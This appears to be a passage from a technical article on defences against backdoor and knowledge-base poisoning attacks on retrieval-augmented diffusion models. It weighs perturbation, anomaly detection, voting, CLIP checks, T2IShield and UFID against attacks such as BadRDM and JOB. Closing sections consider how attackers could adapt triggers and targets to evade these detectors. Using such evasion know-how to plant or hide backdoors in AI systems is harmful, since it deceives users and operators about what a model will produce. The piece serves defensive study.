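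Text perturbation, the defence that needs the least computation, changes the prompt slightly before the search to try to break the trigger. An odd string such as "ab." works only if it reaches the encoder intact, so changing a few words or letters should sometimes disable it. An ordinary description usually keeps its meaning after such changes, since "a notebook computer on a table" means much the same as "a laptop on the table".

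Text perturbation barely affected BadRDM. Fang and colleagues measured an ASR of 96.3% with it and 96.4% without it. It also worsened clean FID from 21.6 to 26.3 and reduced the similarity of clean pictures to their prompts from 0.304 to 0.277. Fang and colleagues attribute the failure to a link between trigger and target that is strong enough to survive changes to individual words. The attack may also have survived because each trigger appears twice in the prompt, so a change to one copy can leave the other intact.

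A filter that deletes non-words would remove triggers such as "ab." and "cf.", but not natural ones such as "I love" or "Van Gogh style". It would also miss JOB's phrases, which consist of English words. A newer language model might flag the odder phrases, such as "near deep huge furry forest", but it would probably also flag many clumsy prompts from ordinary users.

Any such filter has to check the complete prompt sent to the retriever. Tran and colleagues describe AIP, which attacks text-answering systems by hiding a rare but natural phrase in the instructions accompanying a user's question. An image service that adds its own style template to every prompt would need to run the filter after adding the template.

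### Detecting triggered prompts from their embeddings

Fang and colleagues applied two anomaly detectors, activation clustering and isolation forest, to BadRDM's retriever. Both could also run on live prompts. Activation clustering had an AUC of 0.64 and isolation forest 0.73. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

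These scores are too low for a busy service. Suppose it receives a million prompts a day, 100 of them triggered, and the operator accepts a false alarm rate of 5%. The isolation forest caught 21.3% of triggered prompts at that rate, so the daily totals would be

$$0.213\times100\approx21\ \text{caught},\qquad 0.05\times999{,}900\approx50{,}000\ \text{false alarms}$$

The isolation forest would catch 21 triggered prompts and miss 79, and only about one alarm in 2,350 would be genuine. Reviewing the alarms at five seconds each would take 69 hours every day. Activation clustering would raise as many false alarms and catch only 16 of the triggered prompts. For half of its alarms to be genuine, the isolation forest would have to catch the same 21 prompts with a false alarm rate of about 0.002%.

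Besides the short triggers, a likely reason for the poor detection is that BadRDM moves the embedding of a triggered prompt close to those of ordinary prompts about the target. The embedding of "ab. a laptop on the table" then resembles that of "a tiger in the forest", so it looks normal on its own. Neither detector checks for the anomaly, which is the mismatch between the prompt's words and its embedding.

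### Comparing the retrieved pictures with one another

Tran and colleagues sort defences for text systems by the stage at which they act: retrieval, reranking, generation and traceback. Some generation-stage defences process each retrieved item separately and then combine the results. The best-known example, RobustRAG (2024), has the language model answer the question once for each retrieved passage, using only that passage, and builds the final answer from keywords that enough of these answers share. One planted passage can then corrupt only one of the separate answers, and the keywords shared by the others determine the final answer. Tran and colleagues also cite work up to 2026 that flags or filters corrupted evidence at this stage.

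The operator of an image generator, which has no keywords to count, could instead generate one picture from each retrieved image and compare the results. With *k* = 4, this takes four generations. It would take less compute to compare the four retrieved embeddings and discard the one least like the others before generating anything.

Either version helps only if most of the retrieved pictures are sound. That often isn't the case in attacks on RDMs:

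| Attack | Planted pictures among the four retrieved | What the majority shows |
|---|---|---|
| BadRDM with four planted pictures | About 3.5 on average | The attacker's target |
| BadRDM with a clean database | None | Usually the attacker's target |
| JOB | Up to four | The attacker's target when the search succeeds |
| One universal image | One at most | What the user asked for |

BadRDM can average 3.5 planted pictures per triggered prompt only if at least 75% of those prompts retrieve three or more planted pictures. If a user asks for a desk and the search returns three pictures of tigers and one of a desk, the filter removes the picture of the desk.

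In the clean-database row, the attack still worked 81.2% of the time with no planted pictures to outvote, which is an even bigger problem for this kind of defence. Retrieving more pictures doesn't restore a majority of clean ones either, since BadRDM kept working at *k* = 32.

Retrieving more images might work better against JOB, which doesn't alter the encoder. In the supplement to *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases*, JOB was most effective at *k* = 4, out of six values from 2 to 32. The paper attributes this to larger values of *k* bringing in more irrelevant images, which the attacker didn't plant. But if JOB's phrase describes the target, many of the extra images will also show the target, and the attacker can plant more.

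Voting works better against trigger-free attacks. A universal image that ranks first for nearly every prompt takes only one of the four places, and the other three pictures should match the request. Planting several such images would remove this advantage.

### Comparing the retrieved pictures with the prompt

A more promising check ignores how the retrieved pictures relate to one another and compares each with the user's words, using a model that didn't come from the retriever's supplier. With a clean copy of CLIP it would work as follows:

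1. Encode the prompt with the clean text encoder.
2. Encode the retrieved pictures with the clean image encoder, or use the stored embeddings if they come from the same CLIP.
3. Calculate the cosine between the prompt and each picture.
4. Discard pictures below a threshold, and generate from the prompt alone if none remain.

For BadRDM, the gap between the scores of matching and unrelated pictures should be wide, since a matching picture usually scores about 0.3 and an unrelated one about 0.14. A clean encoder should still place the prompt "ab. a laptop on the table" near laptops, so four tiger pictures would get the lower score. Rejecting pictures that score below 0.2 would remove all four, whether or not the attacker had planted them.

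Fang and colleagues argue that a clean CLIP can't easily expose the backdoor, since the victim knows neither the trigger nor the target and the poisoned retriever returns accurate pictures for clean prompts. This is a good argument against an audit before use, but it doesn't apply to a check on each request, which examines triggered prompts when they arrive and requires no list of triggers.

For a standard RDM, an operator with a clean CLIP could more simply use it for the search, as described earlier, than run a separate check. The check is more useful when the encoder is hard to replace. If the supplier has altered both encoders, replacing them means re-encoding the whole database, while the check encodes only the four retrieved pictures, provided that the database includes the pictures themselves. The check could also work for an agent that finds reference pictures through a web search,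 where the operator has no encoder to replace.

False alarms would be more common for rare subjects and abstract prompts, which may have no close match in the database. Their rate is unknown, but each one does little harm because the user still gets a picture, and the RDM handles unusual prompts best when it uses only the prompt's embedding, which must come from the clean encoder.

JOB would probably pass a check that uses CLIP, because its search favours phrases that raise the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the planted pictures, which is what the check measures. The prompt includes the words "with a casually yellow treat", so the clean encoder may score a picture of a banana as a match.

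A vision-language model might do better, because the operator can ask it whether each picture shows a desk. If each answer took a tenth of a second, checking four pictures would take 0.4 seconds, about half the time an RDM needs to generate one image. The operator would have to ask only about the main subject, or the check would reject useful pictures that lack a detail. The check would also need the pictures themselves, and many RDM databases contain only embeddings.

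A second model should also help against images whose pixels an attacker has tuned to one encoder, since Shereen's universal images failed when the attacker didn't know the retriever. It wouldn't help against the recoloured lighthouse, because that image matches the prompt.

All of this is an inference from how the attacks work. Neither Fang and colleagues nor the JOB supplement reports a test that compares retrieved images with the prompt.

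### Looking inside the generator

*T2IShield* (2024) checks the generator during image generation. A normal text-to-image generator receives a separate vector for each word of the prompt, and its cross-attention layers produce a map of the parts of the picture each word influences. For "a cat on a sofa", the map for "cat" should be strongest where the cat appears. A trigger that overrides the prompt makes the maps for different words look alike, so T2IShield flags prompts whose maps are too similar. This similarity is the "assimilation" that AMDET looks for in a text encoder.

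Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) quote T2IShield's published results in *UFID*, their paper on another detector. T2IShield caught 85% of triggered prompts from *Rickrolling the Artist*, and 96% of its alarms were correct. For VillanDiffusion, an attack that makes Stable Diffusion draw one fixed picture, it caught 95% of triggered prompts, and 80% of its alarms were correct. They point out that T2IShield needs access to the model's weights and structure, which a customer of an online service doesn't have.

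T2IShield is of little use in an RDM because the generator receives the whole prompt as one embedding, alongside the retrieved image embeddings, so no maps exist for individual words. Comparing the maps for the prompt and the four retrieved pictures instead wouldn't help, because these inputs should resemble one another in a normal request too, and four pictures of desks are as alike as four pictures of tigers.

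A newer system might encode the prompt word by word with its own clean encoder and receive the retrieved pictures separately. BadRDM's trigger would then be a meaningless string to the generator, and the words' attention maps would probably look normal even though the retrieved pictures changed the result. T2IShield could detect the backdoor only if the poisoned encoder also supplied the word vectors, as in *Rickrolling the Artist*. These are inferences, since Fang and colleagues didn't test T2IShield.

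### Varying the prompt and comparing the outputs

Guan and colleagues' detector, UFID, needs access only to prompts and finished images. It generates one picture from the original prompt and four from versions with a random phrase added, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer". The added phrases should change the pictures considerably if the prompt is clean, but if it contains a trigger, the backdoor should override them and all five pictures should show the target.

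UFID encodes the pictures with CLIP and calculates how alike they are. Apart from a constant factor, the score is their average cosine similarity:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_n$ are the embeddings of the $n=5$ pictures. If the score is above a threshold, UFID refuses the request. Guan and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that triggered outputs vary less, but it concerns generators that take no prompt and receive slightly altered noise. For appended phrases the support comes from experiments.

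UFID gave the best result of any defence in the BadRDM tests, cutting the attack success rate from 96.4% to 40.5%. If Fang and colleagues counted every refused request as a failed attack, UFID blocked about 58% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The similarity between triggered pictures and the target sentence fell only from 0.305 to 0.291, which suggests the pictures UFID let through still showed the target clearly.

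The clean results are less informative. FID and the other measures of clean quality are identical with and without UFID because UFID refuses requests instead of changing pictures. Fang and colleagues don't report how many clean requests it refused, so the 40.5% is hard to judge. Refusing 58% of all requests at random would lower ASR by the same amount.

Guan and colleagues don't state a false alarm rate either, but their precision and recall imply one. Recall $R$ is the share of triggered prompts that UFID flags, and precision $P$ is the share of flagged prompts that are triggered. They made the triggered prompts from the clean ones, so the two groups were apparently the same size, and the false alarm rate is then

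$$\frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}$$

They attacked Stable Diffusion with prompts from two sets of captions, one for portraits and one for Pokémon. The ranges cover both.

| Attack | Recall | Precision | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, one fixed picture | 93–95% | 91–92% | 8–9% |
| *Rickrolling the Artist*, whole prompt replaced | 84–85% | 83–87% | 13–17% |
| *Rickrolling the Artist*, style changed | 81% | 80–82% | 18–20% |
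| Personalization, trigger linked to a toy cat | 72–77% | 73–76% | 23–28% |

The attack that replaces the whole prompt is the most similar to BadRDM. At the false alarm rates for that attack, a service that receives a million prompts a day would refuse 125,000 to 175,000 clean requests, at least two and a half times as many false alarms as the isolation forest would raise.

The rate on an open service could be even higher because of how Guan and colleagues set the threshold. They generate pictures for 20 clean prompts, calculate each picture's average similarity to the others, and use the highest average. When all the prompts describe Pokémon, the pictures have a lot in common, so the threshold is high. Twenty prompts from a general service might cover cats, bridges and birthday cakes, which would lower the threshold. Five versions of "a cat on a sofa" could then exceed it just because they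 all contain a cat.

UFID also generates four extra images per request. Guan and colleagues call the delay acceptable and report that it is small for Stable Diffusion because modern samplers need few steps, but the hardware still has to generate five images instead of one. At the 0.89 seconds per image that Xin and colleagues measured for an RDM, four million extra images a day would keep about 41 more graphics cards running continuously.

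An operator who controls the search could apply the same idea with much less computation by comparing the pictures retrieved for each version of the prompt. Searching 20 million entries takes about a millisecond, so five searches would take less time than a single denoising step. If the versions with "Iron Man" and "Kitchen Dish Washer" return the same top four pictures, something in the prompt is overriding the rest. This might work well against BadRDM, whose planted pictures should keep appearing, but this too is an inference that needs testing.

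### Comparing the output with the prompt

UFID fails when a backdoor's outputs vary as much as clean ones do. Guan and colleagues found this with BadT2I, which can replace a motorbike with a bicycle while the rest of the scene still varies. The scores for clean and triggered prompts overlapped so much that UFID could hardly distinguish them.

Their remedy adds a second score, which rises when CLIP measures a poor match between the picture and the prompt. With it, in tests on 100 prompts for each version of BadT2I, AUC was 0.94 for replaced objects, 0.90 for added patches and 0.86 for changed styles. This is the published method most similar to the check on retrieved pictures, although it examines the finished output.

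The extra score should work well against BadRDM, because a tiger is a poor match for a prompt about a laptop. Fang and colleagues describe only the comparison of altered prompts, so their 40.5% probably doesn't include the extra score. The CLIP model used to score the match must have a clean text encoder, since the poisoned one would rate the tiger as a good match for the triggered prompt.

Comparing the output with the prompt can cause false alarms, because RDMs often draw the wrong thing without any attack. Checking the retrieved pictures avoids this problem. A judge as strict as the one in the JOB tests would flag more than a third of normal outputs. A looser standard would reduce the false alarms but also let through pictures that partly match the prompt.

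Wei and colleagues list prompt filters and safety checkers as widely used ways to control content without retraining the generator. An ordinary safety checker might block an image of a gun or pornography whatever caused it, which makes it valuable against the most harmful targets, but it wouldn't block a banana or a company's logo.

If a bad picture still reaches a user, a record of the retrieved images can help the operator find the cause, a process Tran and colleagues call traceback. With *k* = 4, the operator has only four entries to examine. Deleting them might stop an attack that relies on planted pictures, but not BadRDM, whose retriever would find substitutes. The operator could tell the two cases apart by running the same prompt through a clean retriever. If the strange pictures disappear from the results, the supplied retriever is at fault.

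### JOB and attackers who adapt

The JOB supplement contains no tests of defences, and neither does the main paper, according to an online summary of *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases*. There therefore seem to be no published figures for any defence against JOB. UFID would probably do worse against JOB than against BadRDM because the five pictures would vary more. JOB's phrase has to compete with "Iron Man" inside an ordinary encoder, and its attacks often fail to produce the target even without such competition.

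JOB's fluency reward is meant to help its prompts pass a filter for unnatural text, but the supplement reports no test against such a filter. Fang and colleagues tested BadRDM against existing defences, including UFID, without adapting the attack to evade them. The 40.5% ASR with UFID in place therefore doesn't measure how well an adapted attack would perform.

Guan and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about UFID. They used TrojDiff, an attack on generators that take no prompt, and trained the generator to respond to the trigger with a mixture of the target picture and clean pictures. As the share of clean pictures grew, UFID detected fewer triggered inputs, but the attack soon failed because the outputs no longer resembled the target.

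This result depends on the attacker wanting one exact picture, here Mickey Mouse. An attacker who wants any picture of a tiger can vary the pose, setting and style and still succeed every time. BadRDM's attacker could plant a more varied set of tigers, though this would make retrieval somewhat less reliable because varied pictures lie further from their average. Nobody has measured how much this would lower UFID's detection rate.

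BadRDM would be harder to hide from a check in which the operator uses an independent model to compare the retrieved pictures with the prompt. The attacker can't retrain that model, so it must rate the pictures as matching the prompt for the attack to pass. The attacker could use a descriptive phrase as the trigger, as JOB does, or choose a target close to what users already ask for. Either choice rules out the most alarming version of the attack, in which a meaningless string turns any request into any picture.
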